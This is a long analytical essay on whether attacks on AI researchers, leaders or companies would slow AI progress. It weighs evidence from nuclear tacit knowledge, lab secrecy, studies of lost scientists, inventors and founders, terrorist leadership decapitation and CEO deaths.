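The strongest case that a technology can be lost concerns nuclear weapons. In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, even though the physics is in textbooks. If designing a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, and designers stop practising and retire without successors, a country that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent some of that knowledge.

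Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists expected producing the nuclear material to be hard and turning it into a bomb to be easy. Summarising their research in The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task was too simple. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

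MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared the first atomic bomb programme with its successors. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested a bomb a little over two years later. The Soviet Union took four years after the war, even with detailed information from a spy at Los Alamos. Britain took more than five years from its decision to build a bomb, though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If written knowledge were enough, the later programmes should have been faster. The comparison is only suggestive, because both countries were poorer than the United States and had to build an industry to supply the fissile material.

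They also interviewed American weapon designers, who described their work as a matter of judgement. Computer simulations did not settle whether a design would work, and newcomers needed years beside experienced colleagues to learn how far to trust the simulations. The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and some designers worried that their successors would never acquire that judgement.

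A later episode supports them. In the 2000s the United States needed to remake a material for its ageing warheads, but it had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that this had contributed to a delay of at least a year. The engineers did recover the process, so the loss was temporary.

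On MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, forgetting would be slow, because designers would have to stop practising for long enough that the experienced ones were gone. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of unmaking a weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions and setting up new forms of governance. A government could do all this over decades if it wanted to, but an attack on one laboratory would accomplish far less.

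Most of what made nuclear knowledge fragile is missing in AI. A few state laboratories employed nearly all the weapon designers, and secrecy laws kept them from taking their skills elsewhere. AI researchers work for competing companies that often hire from each other. Without tests, weapon designers could not check their judgements, whereas AI researchers can try an idea on a small model and often have an answer within days. DeepSeek took four months and the Soviet Union took four years, but DeepSeek was reproducing a training method, while the Soviet Union was building an industry.

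The nuclear evidence does apply to AI in one respect. Researchers cannot learn everything about the largest training runs from small experiments, and few people have worked on those runs. Tacit knowledge about them is therefore less widespread than knowledge of AI in general, and a company's rivals might have to relearn some of it by trial and error. They would have their own experienced staff to do this, though, whereas Britain and the Soviet Union could rely on such staff only in part.

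AI may also be changing where expertise is kept. When a model finds an algorithm with no human input, some of the expertise is in the model's weights, which a company can copy perfectly, unlike the skills of a retiring engineer. But if the company keeps the weights private, nobody else can use that expertise, and employees who change jobs cannot take it with them as they would their own skills.

### Are the laboratories publishing less?

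Leading companies became less open about their methods well before 2025. *Timeline of OpenAI* describes how the company moved between 2019 and 2021 from releasing models openly to offering controlled access over the internet. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or compute. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, long known for its scientific papers, had made it harder for its researchers to publish and was holding back some work on generative AI for six months.

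The best systematic evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score companies on how much they disclose about their data, compute, models and policies. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of that fall may be because the researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies. Much of the information the index covers would also not help a rival build AI.

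The evidence on Chinese companies is mixed, but it does not show that they have become more secretive as a group. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored below the average in 2025, but earlier editions had not included them, so their scores do not show a trend. DeepSeek published R1's method twice that year, the second time in more detail, whereas Alibaba did not release the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max. Moonshot AI and Z.AI were still releasing weights in 2026.

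In 2026 the American companies published a great deal, but mostly about what their models had found. When OpenAI released ten proofs that summer, it included computer-checkable versions and a model-written account of how each proof came together. Willison (2026) noted that the model's reasoning remained unpublished and that he wanted to see the prompts. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT reports how much text the model generated while finding the algorithm, but it is about the algorithm, not how Anthropic trained the model. A count of papers would therefore miss the change in what these companies publish. Anyone can use their theorems, but would learn little from them about how to build a comparable model.

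Secrecy weakens premise 3, because followers get less help from the leader and each company holds more knowledge that would be lost if the company were. The effect would be largest for smaller developers, which depend on published work and have the least money to repeat experiments. It may be modest among the leaders, because people still change jobs and selling a product reveals that it works, which was the most useful thing DeepSeek learned from o1.

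Secrecy also makes companies solve the same problems separately. This is wasteful, but it means that several teams gain the tacit knowledge that comes from working out a method themselves. With more openness, one team might have understood the method while the others copied it. The o1 case suggests that a secret method can stay exclusive for months. The knowledge would be lost only if nobody practised it for much longer than that.

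## How replaceable are researchers?

Much of the skill needed to train a large model is held by the people who have done it, so losing some of them should set the work back. A team may never be as good again after losing a member, even if the field hardly slows down. The futility argument strictly needs only the field to keep up its pace. Premise 2, that each developer can replace the people it loses, is a claim about teams, and the research on teams is much less favourable to it.

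Neither effect is easy to measure, because people seldom leave at random. Good researchers leave failing laboratories for successful ones, so simply comparing laboratories that lost staff with those that did not would confuse cause with effect. Economists have avoided this problem by studying losses unrelated to how the research was going, such as those from political purges, wartime bombing and early deaths.

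### Dismissals and bombs in German universities

On 7 April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to dismiss Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. It later extended the law to Austria, and by 1940 it had dismissed 15.0% of the physicists, 14.1% of the chemists and 18.7% of the mathematicians at German and Austrian universities. Allied bombing later destroyed some science departments completely and missed others. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of losing staff with those of losing buildings.

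The comparison works because the shocks were so uneven. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians and almost 10% of its chemists, but not one physicist. Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, an earlier version of the study, describes the data: a list of every scientist in the physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in seven years between 1926 and 1980, with their publications in leading journals. In simplified form, he estimated

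*Y(d, t) = a(d) + b(t) + h(t) × H(d) + k(t) × K(d)*

where *Y(d, t)* is the output of department *d* in year *t*, *H(d)* is the share of its scientists whom the government dismissed, and *K(d)* is the share of its buildings that bombs destroyed. The term *a(d)* allows for some departments always being better than others, and *b(t)* for whatever affected every department in a given year. That leaves *h(t)* and *k(t)*, the effects of the two shocks. Because they can differ from year to year, they show whether the damage lasted.

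Departments that lost 10% of their scientists saw output fall by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and they were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years later. Losing 10% of their buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and bombed departments had caught up by 1961. A standard deviation measures how widely output varied between departments. If output had followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 would have taken a department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and a fall of 0.05 to the 48th.

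Some departments lost more than half of their staff, and the shortfall lasted for decades. Waldinger estimated that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output of articles in leading journals by about a third between 1933 and 1980.

This is strong evidence that an organisation cannot easily replace its researchers. The departments shrank, but that explains only part of their decline. Much of it came from hiring, because departments that had lost good scientists went on to appoint weaker ones. Losing eminent scientists was especially damaging because they had attracted other good people.

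However, the finding compares departments with each other. If a promising chemist chose a post at an untouched department over one at a purged department, the gap between the two widened without German chemistry losing anything. The purge also removed more than a thousand academics, whereas the futility argument concerns the loss of one person, company or building. The contrast between staff and buildings may not apply to AI either. Waldinger cautions that research has since come to rely much more on expensive equipment, and frontier AI relies on it about as heavily as any research does.

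In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger found that Ukrainian scientists published only about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion, even though the war had damaged 22% of the top universities and about 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. These figures do not separate the effect of losing people from the effect of losing buildings, and it is too early to know whether the decline will last.

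### The colleagues and the émigrés

The German departments declined even though the scientists who stayed mostly did not. In another study, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger compared scientists who had kept their posts but lost many colleagues in their department with those who had kept their posts and lost none. He found no sign that losing colleagues, even very good ones, lowered a scientist's own output.

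*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) cites Waldinger's estimates that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Researchers seem to depend heavily on the few people they work with directly and much less on their other colleagues.

Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and the majority found posts at foreign universities, many in the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patenting in the fields where émigré chemists had worked with American patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. Most of the increase came from inventors new to those fields, and the émigrés did not noticeably raise the productivity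 of inventors already there.

Émigrés may have gone to America because their fields were about to flourish there. To account for this, Moser and her colleagues used the earlier research fields of all the dismissed chemists, including those who never reached America, to predict where émigrés would have an effect. They still found a substantial increase.

The émigré study gives the futility argument considerable support. The United States gained part of what Germany lost, so chemistry as a whole lost less than the German departments did. But the émigrés were alive and could teach, so the study is a reasonable guide to what happens when researchers resign, flee or see their employer close, but a poor guide to what happens when they die.

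### When an eminent scientist dies early

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. The scientists had an average of 47 co-authors each, which gave 5,267 scientist-collaborator pairs. The economists matched each collaborator with a similar scientist whose eminent co-author was still alive and whose publications had followed the same path until the death.

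After the death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The fall was larger for collaborators whose topics were closest to the dead scientist's. It was no larger when the dead scientist had good connections to the main funding agency, which suggests that the cause was not the loss of help in getting grants. Azoulay and his co-authors concluded that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas.

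A study of collaborators cannot show what happened to the field, because other people may have taken up the work. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a later study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, covered everyone in the field. It began with 452 eminent life scientists who had died early, this time including deaths after long illness. The economists used software that compares the content of articles to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, then compared those subfields with 31,142 others led by similar scientists who were still living.

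Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer articles in the affected subfields than the comparison predicted, and other researchers published 8.6% more. These changes imply a net gain of about 5%, because collaborators had accounted for only about 11% of the articles. Their decline reduced total output by roughly 2.3%, while the increase among other researchers added roughly 7.7%. The economists' direct estimate of the overall change was a rise of 5.2%, though it was imprecise. Both effects grew with time, and five years after the death, the other researchers' extra articles fully made up for the ones the collaborators had not written.

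Most of these newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. Nobody seems to have been blocking them, since only three of the 452 scientists had sat on funding panels in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure.

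This result is about as favorable to the futility argument as could be expected. However, the counts exclude articles that the eminent scientist wrote or co-wrote, so they do not measure what that scientist would have gone on to write. The newcomers also drew on different literature and moved the subfield in a new direction. Whatever the dead scientist was about to discover may have come years later, even though the subfield was busier.

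Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few very large teams do nearly all the work. Training frontier models is similar, since an outsider with a good idea and a modest grant cannot afford to start. Research on small models is much more like the life sciences, and many ideas later used in large models could start there.

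### Inventors and their partners

Inventors who work for companies are probably a better comparison for AI engineers than professors are. Jaravel and colleagues used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They paired each one with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. Then they compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of their living matches.

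Eight years later, the survivors were earning 4% less than they would have otherwise, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15%. The losses had grown over those years, partly because inventions take time and projects already under way hid the damage at first. The survivors also did not find equally good partners afterwards.

However, other inventors at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the person who died suffered no significant harm, even in firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, where harm should have been easiest to see. Their chances of being employed and their patenting even rose slightly, perhaps because someone got the promotion or budget the death had freed up. Inventors who had worked only with the dead person's co-inventors were unaffected.

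So firms could apparently replace someone who died, but that person's partners could not. Jaravel and colleagues attribute this to "team-specific capital", the skills and knowledge that are useful only within a particular partnership. Partners build it up over several projects together, so an equally talented newcomer cannot replace it immediately. The survivors' patents fell by about 9% overall, but those without the dead partner fell by only about 3%, so most of the lost patents were joint work.

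These partnerships can survive a change of employer. When colleagues move together, their old employer loses the partnership but the industry keeps it. Jaravel and colleagues looked at teams that applied for a patent in 2002 and at the members' other patents from 1997 to 2007. Of those other patents, 30.4% also named someone else from the team. The share was 21.6% among those owned by a different organisation.

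The typical inventor in these records belonged to one small team, however, while a frontier model can have hundreds of contributors. In a group that large, each partnership accounts for less of the work, but more partnerships have to function at once. The patent data cannot show which effect matters more.

### Departures from AI companies

No study of this kind exists for AI companies, and there may never be a good one, because there are so few companies and they change so fast. The closest evidence is a series of peaceful departures by researchers.

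OpenAI has repeatedly lost senior researchers but has remained a leading AI developer. Around the end of 2020, its vice-president of research left with several colleagues, including some who had worked on its language model GPT-3, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month that Anthropic made its first Claude model public. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places on Artificial Analysis' index.

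It is unclear whether the departures harmed OpenAI, because nobody can know how fast it would have moved if those people had stayed. The company was also growing quickly and raising a great deal of money, which could have hidden a serious loss. A university department with a fixed number of posts cannot outgrow its losses, which may be one reason the German departments took so long to recover.

In 2024 OpenAI also lost its chief scientist, who started Safe Superintelligence, and its chief technology officer, who started Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model that September and released GPT-5 the following August. Neither new company was among the seven developers at or near the frontier in late 2026, although outsiders cannot really judge Safe Superintelligence's progress because it set out to release no products before superintelligence. Famous researchers and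 plenty of investment were evidently not enough to build another company like Anthropic quickly.

Meta's 2025 hiring campaign is an example of a company buying expertise it lacked. After releasing a disappointing model that April, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new laboratory, and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim Meta executives called exaggerated. At least eight OpenAI researchers went to Meta that summer. A few of Meta's recruits left within weeks.

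By September 2026 Meta ranked third on the index, one place behind OpenAI, which had lost the researchers. Meta had also spent heavily on chips, so the recruits were not responsible for all of its progress. But the recruiting campaign did not push OpenAI out of the leading group, and the industry had one more company near the frontier.

Offers of $100 million are some evidence that a few researchers are hard to replace, since they suggest that companies expect these people to make a large difference to company results. But a researcher can be worth that much to a company while having only a small effect on the pace of the whole field. If two companies are competing for a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, arriving three months before the other may be worth billions to the winner, while customers get the technology at most three months sooner.

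All of these people left alive, so they could give notice, hand over their work and answer former colleagues' questions. Most of them went on doing AI research elsewhere. Their departures are decent evidence about a company's ability to fill posts, but they overstate how well the field would cope if the same researchers stopped work altogether. Later sections cover the removal of chief executives and the killing of nuclear scientists, where the loss was sudden and often permanent.

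### When AI writes the code

Every estimate of what happens when researchers die or lose their jobs comes from a time when only people could do research. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of the research. This should make engineers easier to replace, at least for routine work. When the only person who understood a program leaves, a model can read, explain and repair it. A company can also start more copies of a model in minutes if it has the chips, whereas a new engineer needs months to become useful.

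This change also helps the whole field, because each leading company has its own models and smaller developers can rent good ones or download open-weight ones. A rival taking over a lost company's work would need fewer experienced engineers than it would have in 2023.

The effect on people whose work the models cannot yet do is less clear. Suppose 80 of a laboratory's 100 researchers mainly write code and the other 20 mainly decide what to try next. If models take over the coding and the laboratory keeps only the 20, each of them does 5% of the human work instead of 1%. The laboratory would depend on fewer people, and perhaps more on each of them. If the models also get good at deciding what to try, that dependence will shrink again.

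OpenAI's model found an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but people still had to make the result readable. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check a proof. A decision to start an expensive training run is harder to check, because nobody knows whether the run was worthwhile until somebody has paid for it.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much a laboratory still depends on its staff, because most of the code may be routine and the progress may come from a few decisions about what to build. People's own impressions of how much AI helps them are not much better. In early 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the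 tools had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown has probably gone, but people have not necessarily become better at judging how much the models help.

Senior researchers may also become harder to replace over time. Junior engineers have usually learned judgement by doing routine work beside experienced colleagues, much as American weapon designers did. If companies give that work to models and hire fewer juniors, they will have fewer people ready to take over when a senior researcher leaves. This will matter only if today's experienced staff retire before models can work without their judgement. Most of those staff are still young, so the models could well reach that point first.

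## Does removing leaders break an organisation?

Leaders do different work from researchers. They raise money, settle disputes and decide what an organisation will attempt, so studies of lost scientists are a poor guide to the effects of losing a leader. The futility argument explicitly covers leaders, since Yudkowsky wrote that AI would go on if anything happened to Altman.

Much of the research on how organisations cope with losing leaders concerns terrorist groups and insurgencies. Political scientists use the term leadership decapitation for killing, capturing or removing an organisation's leaders to weaken it. Scholars still disagree about whether it works, and the futility argument would be stronger if it didn't. Until 2012 most scholars who had written about decapitation thought it failed, but two studies published that year found that it often worked.

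### Groups that outlived their leaders

Jenna Jordan, a political scientist who later studied attacks on nuclear scientists with Rachel Whitlark, made the best-known case against decapitation in 2009. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, she examined 298 incidents from 1945 to 2004 in which someone targeted the leaders of a terrorist group. She counted an incident as a success only if the group then stayed inactive for two years, and 17% met that standard.

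That figure means little by itself, because terrorist groups also collapse for other reasons. Jordan therefore compared groups that had lost a leader with groups that had not. Those that had lost a leader were less likely to collapse (53% did, against 70% of the others), according to The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011). The 53% is higher than the 17% partly because it counts groups instead of incidents, and a group may lose several leaders before it collapses.

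Older and larger groups best withstood the loss of their leaders. Religious groups were the most resistant, and groups built on a political ideology such as Marxism were the least resistant. Hamas and the Basque separatist group ETA responded to losing leaders with more attacks or deadlier ones, while such losses made little difference to FARC, a Marxist group in Colombia.

According to Miller's (2023) review of Jordan's 2019 book *Leadership Decapitation*, Jordan's theory is that bureaucracy, popular support and ideology help a group survive the loss of its leader. She tested it on 1,276 cases of leadership decapitation from 1970 to 2016. A group with a bureaucracy has rules and fixed roles, so members know who takes over and what that person should do. Popular support brings in money, recruits and information that do not depend on the leader. A strong ideology gives members a reason to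 continue without the leader. Hamas has all three, and its leadership has survived 81 such cases.

The results in Jordan's book are more mixed than its reputation suggests. Removing the top leader reduced terrorist activity more than removing people just below, which suggests that leaders matter. But Islamist groups were 2.87 times as likely as others to resume attacks within a year of losing a leader, and Jordan expects removing leaders to have little effect on groups such as Hamas, al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

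In a set of reviews introduced by Tankel's *No Silver Bullets*, Craig Whiteside of the US Naval War College agrees with Jordan's conclusion but disputes some of her numbers. Her source lists five attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006, but Whiteside has collected 1,104 statements that the group issued that year, and more than 90% of them claim at least one attack. An undercount that large could hide either a rise or a fall in attacks after a leader's death.

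Whiteside thinks a better account of this group would have helped Jordan's case. When its founder died in 2006, the group chose a little-known administrator to succeed him and set standards for later leaders, so that authority belonged to the post rather than the person. It grew into Islamic State, which has since replaced more leaders without losing the allegiance of its provinces. Losing its founder seems to have made the group harder to break.

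### Two studies that found the opposite

Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, measured how long 207 terrorist groups lasted between 1970 and 2008. According to Jordan's (2012) critical review of the work, *Article Review 15*, groups that had lost their top leader were between 3.6 and 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not. Whether the leader had been killed or captured made no measurable difference.

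The effect faded as groups aged, and little or none remained after about twenty years. One likely reason is that a new group depends on its founder's personal authority, whereas an old one has had time to develop routines and has probably changed leaders before. Another is that fragile groups collapse earlier, so those that reach twenty years were always hard to destroy. Both would produce the same pattern, but only the first implies that an organisation can make itself safer.

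In *Does Decapitation Work?*, published in the same issue, Johnston studied insurgencies instead of terrorist groups. He argued that earlier researchers had neglected what would have happened if the leader had stayed. Governments tend to kill or capture leaders at turning points in a war, when they may already be close to winning or losing. Simply comparing campaigns with and without the removal of a leader therefore mixes the effect of the removal with the effect of how the war was already going.

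Johnston compared successful attempts to remove a top leader with failed ones. He found 118 attempts, 46 of them successful, in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. If luck largely decides which attempts succeed, what happened after the failed ones shows roughly how the other campaigns would have gone with the leader still in place. He checked the role of luck by testing whether the factors that usually help a government win also predicted which attempts would succeed, and in general they did not.

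*The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*, Johnston's own summary, published by the Belfer Center, reports that removing an insurgent leader raised the chance of the campaign ending within a year by roughly 25%. Governments were almost 33% more likely to defeat insurgents in years when an attempt to remove a leader succeeded than in years when one failed. Insurgents who lost their leader also tended to carry out fewer attacks and kill fewer people. But Johnston called removing leaders no "silver bullet" and thought it worked better as part of a larger strategy than alone.

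### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted as success. Suppose that a group with its leader in place has a 5% chance of ending in any year, and that losing the leader multiplies this by 3.6, the bottom of Price's range, to give 18%. The chance of ending within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, where *h* is the yearly chance, so losing the leader raises the two-year chance from about 10% to about 33%. Jordan would count about two-thirds of these cases as failures, because the groups would still be active after two years, while Price would report that decapitation had more than tripled the yearly risk.

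The 5% is invented, but the result is close to Price's finding that about 30% of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years. Price objected to judging decapitation by whether a group collapses within two years, because the effects may last longer. Jordan replied that if a group takes ten years to collapse, something else may well have destroyed it. Both points are reasonable, because a longer time frame makes slow effects easier to see but their cause harder to identify.

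The choice of comparison group matters at least as much. Jordan found that 70% of groups with intact leadership collapsed, against 53% of the rest, but this gap may reflect which groups lose their leaders rather than the effect of losing them. A group that falls apart in its first few months seldom survives long enough for anyone to remove its leader, so it is counted as a group that collapsed with its leader in place. Governments also have more reason to pursue the leaders of large, durable groups. Jordan broke her results down by age, size and type, which reduces the problem but cannot remove it.

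Jordan objected that a group in Johnston's comparison that survived one failed attempt on its leader may have lost a leader on another occasion, and that his data stop in 2003, before many killings that did not end the groups concerned. She also argued that researchers judging decapitation as a policy have to include groups that nobody targeted. That is a fair point about policy, but Johnston's comparison is the most convincing of the three on the narrower question of whether organisations do worse without their leaders, and it suggests that many do.

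The researchers disagree about which groups are fragile. Jordan found religious groups the most resilient, Price found nationalist groups more resilient than religious ones, and Johnston found no clear difference by type. They also interpret individual cases differently. Johnston writes that capturing the leader of Shining Path, a Peruvian communist group, in 1992 crippled its bid for power, but Jordan attributes the group's decline mainly to weak organisation and the loss of local support.

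This research therefore does not prove the futility argument's claim that organisations easily withstand the loss of a leader. It is also hard to use as evidence that an AI company would or would not be harmed by such a loss, because insurgents, unlike an AI company, face an army that can exploit the confusion to destroy them. No study of militant groups measured how much delay the loss of a leader caused.

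### Iran in 2026

In 2026 the United States and Israel killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior political figures, but the regime survived. By May Khamenei's son was Supreme Leader and the Revolutionary Guards were still in power, according to Anand Toprani and Dillon Prochnicki's essay *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026).

Toprani and Prochnicki argue that killing leaders can bring down a regime only when authority is concentrated in the leader, the elite's commitment to the regime is weakening, and there is no tested way to choose a successor. Iran met none of these conditions. Several institutions shared power, and the Supreme Leader acted partly as an arbiter between them. The people who controlled the armed forces had money and positions to lose if the regime fell, and a clerical assembly had the job of choosing the next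 leader. Iran had also spent two decades preparing for the loss of leaders by giving regional commanders authority to act alone.

Toprani and Prochnicki's main example of a regime that did meet the conditions is Nazi Germany, where resistance ended almost as soon as Hitler killed himself in April 1945. But Allied armies had by then overrun most of the country and the regime would have fallen within weeks anyway, which weakens the evidence. They themselves call the case an extreme outlier. They also drew their conditions from a handful of cases whose outcomes they already knew, so Iran's fit with the theory is only a weak test of it.

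Survival is a low standard, as they point out. The Soviet Union outlasted Stalin, but within three years his successor had denounced him, released prisoners and reversed major policies. In Iran it was still unclear in May how much authority the new Supreme Leader had over the Revolutionary Guards. After a few months, observers can tell that a regime has not collapsed, but not whether it will behave as it did before.

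### Why companies are different

Price did not think his results applied to organisations in general. He wrote that removing leaders can work only if they matter to the organisation and are hard to replace. He thought terrorist groups were unusual on both counts because they are violent, clandestine and driven by values.

Violence makes it harder to replace a leader because people in danger form close-knit groups, which are less stable when the leader changes. A terrorist leader also has no legal authority and has to rely on charisma, which a successor may lack. Secrecy makes the problem worse because leaders have reason to avoid writing down procedures, which would help the police, and training a deputy, who might seize power. The leader of Shining Path, for example, prepared nobody to command in his absence. Finally, a group held together by beliefs needs a leader who can inspire people,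 which good managers often can't do.

A company has almost none of these weaknesses. A new chief executive has legal authority from the day of appointment. Staff contracts, leases and bank accounts are in the company's name, so they stay valid when its leader changes. Managers keep written records, and the board of directors must find a successor. Shareholders have good reason to support that successor because they want their investment to keep its value. Companies also have the protection of the police, who hunt terrorist groups.

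Values are a partial exception. OpenAI began as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Some people join AI companies because they believe in such a mission or in the person who describes it, and they might work less willingly for a replacement. But their salaries and shares also give them a reason to keep working.

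Jordan's objections to Price strengthen the case that companies can withstand losing their leaders. She pointed out that many terrorist groups do keep records, pay their members and develop bureaucracies, and she thinks those groups are the hardest to break. If she is right, companies should be even more resilient, because they do all three to a far greater extent. Although Jordan and Price disagree about terrorist groups, both would probably predict that a large corporation would survive.

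Price's example of an organisation that copes well with losing its leaders is the drug cartel, which is violent and secret but exists to make money. He cites a leaked 2010 report by US Customs and Border Protection, which concluded that removing key cartel leaders had no effect on the drug trade. The death of Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993 did not do catastrophic damage to the cocaine industry. Buyers still wanted cocaine, and other traffickers supplied it. This is one of the few cases in the literature that concern a whole industry, and it supports the futility argument fairly well.

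The cartels are also evidence about whether attacks would frighten people out of AI. Price writes that in for-profit organisations, money usually attracts a steady stream of successors even when the job is extremely dangerous. Most executives presumably tolerate danger less well than traffickers do, and they have safer ways to get rich. Still, whoever runs a leading AI company can make a great deal of money, and companies can pay for protection.

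### When a chief executive dies or falls ill

*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) covers 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. As with researchers, sudden deaths are useful evidence because they seldom depend on how well the company was doing.

On average, a chief executive's sudden death changed very little. Share prices fell 1.72% on the day of the announcement relative to what market movements would have predicted, but over four days the fall was 1.02%, which could have been chance. Average profitability did not change significantly, and the companies were no more likely to fail than similar ones whose chief executives had lived.

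These averages hide large effects in both directions. In a tenth of the cases the share price fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. Shareholders evidently thought some companies had lost an excellent leader and others would be better off with somebody new. They were often right. Over the next three years, the third of companies whose share prices reacted worst failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable companies, and the third whose share prices reacted best failed 5.7 percentage points less often.

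Share prices fell most after the deaths of younger chief executives and of those at small or newly listed companies. They tended to rise after the deaths of old chief executives who had been in the job for a long time. Together, these characteristics explained only a small part of the variation. Jenter and colleagues conclude that capable executives are scarce and that boards often fail to match them well with companies. So a listed company cannot always replace its chief executive with someone as good, though it usually carries on and sometimes does better.

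Smaller companies seem to suffer more. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used data on nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms to study what happened when a chief executive went into hospital. The same person was in charge before and after, so the comparison doesn't depend on a successor's ability. INSEAD (2020) reported that profitability fell by 7% in a year when the chief executive spent five to seven days in hospital. The illness of other senior managers did much less damage.

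The effects were larger in growing firms and in industries that depend on skilled staff. Both descriptions fit AI companies, which counts against the futility argument. However, a firm has no successor in place when its leader is in hospital for a week, and a small firm may have nobody else who can sign a contract or calm a worried customer. An AI company with thousands of employees has many people who can do both.

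Size may not protect companies everywhere. *CEO deaths and credit relationships* (Natividad, 2025) found that firms in Peru whose chief executives died had lower sales, borrowed less and were more likely to close than very similar firms. This was true of firms across a range of sizes. Lenders rated the firms as riskier immediately after the death. American companies may cope better because they can hire from a larger pool of managers and have other ways to raise money.

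### When a founder dies

The strongest evidence that leaders matter comes from young companies. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) studied nearly 1,500 Norwegian entrepreneurs who died. It counted anyone who had owned at least a tenth of a firm when it began as an entrepreneur. Among the larger startups, the entrepreneur's death reduced sales by about 60% on average. Smaller startups were more likely to close.

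Becker and Hvide tested whether these losses came from the turmoil of changing leaders or from losing that particular person. They compared firms run by their founder with firms run by an outside hire. Both kinds had to find a new chief executive at short notice, but the damage was much greater when the founder had died. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, even startups more than eight years old suffered a large and lasting fall in sales. Losing a founder who had put in money but did not work at the firm mattered less.

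American data show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Founding Teams and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2021) matched about 25,000 startups where a member of the founding team had died with similar startups that had no such death. The founding team included everyone who worked there in the first year. After the death, employment was about 16% lower than at the matched firms and revenue about 35% lower. The gap lasted at least ten years, so hiring replacements did not close it. Losing a founder did twice as much harm as losing another early employee.

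Choi and colleagues think that a founding team builds relationships, a reputation and ways of working that are inseparable from its members. This resembles the team-specific capital that Jaravel and colleagues found among inventors.

Like these startups, some frontier AI developers are young, and founders still run several of them. But the typical startup in such data has a few employees, while frontier AI companies employ hundreds or thousands and have large investors with a stake in their survival. The harm to startups was also greatest where the founding team was small. Nobody has measured how a founder's death affects a company that is both so young and so large. It would probably do more harm than the average for listed companies and much less than the 60% in Norway.

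None of these studies tracked where customers went. When a firm lost 60% of its sales, at least some of its would-be customers presumably bought from a competitor instead. A founder can therefore be irreplaceable to a company but not to its industry, just as the dismissed German chemists were a greater loss to their departments than to chemistry as a whole.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The closest thing to a test at a leading AI company was a nonviolent removal on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board announced in the same statement that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would take over immediately and that it expected "a seamless transition" (OpenAI, 2023).

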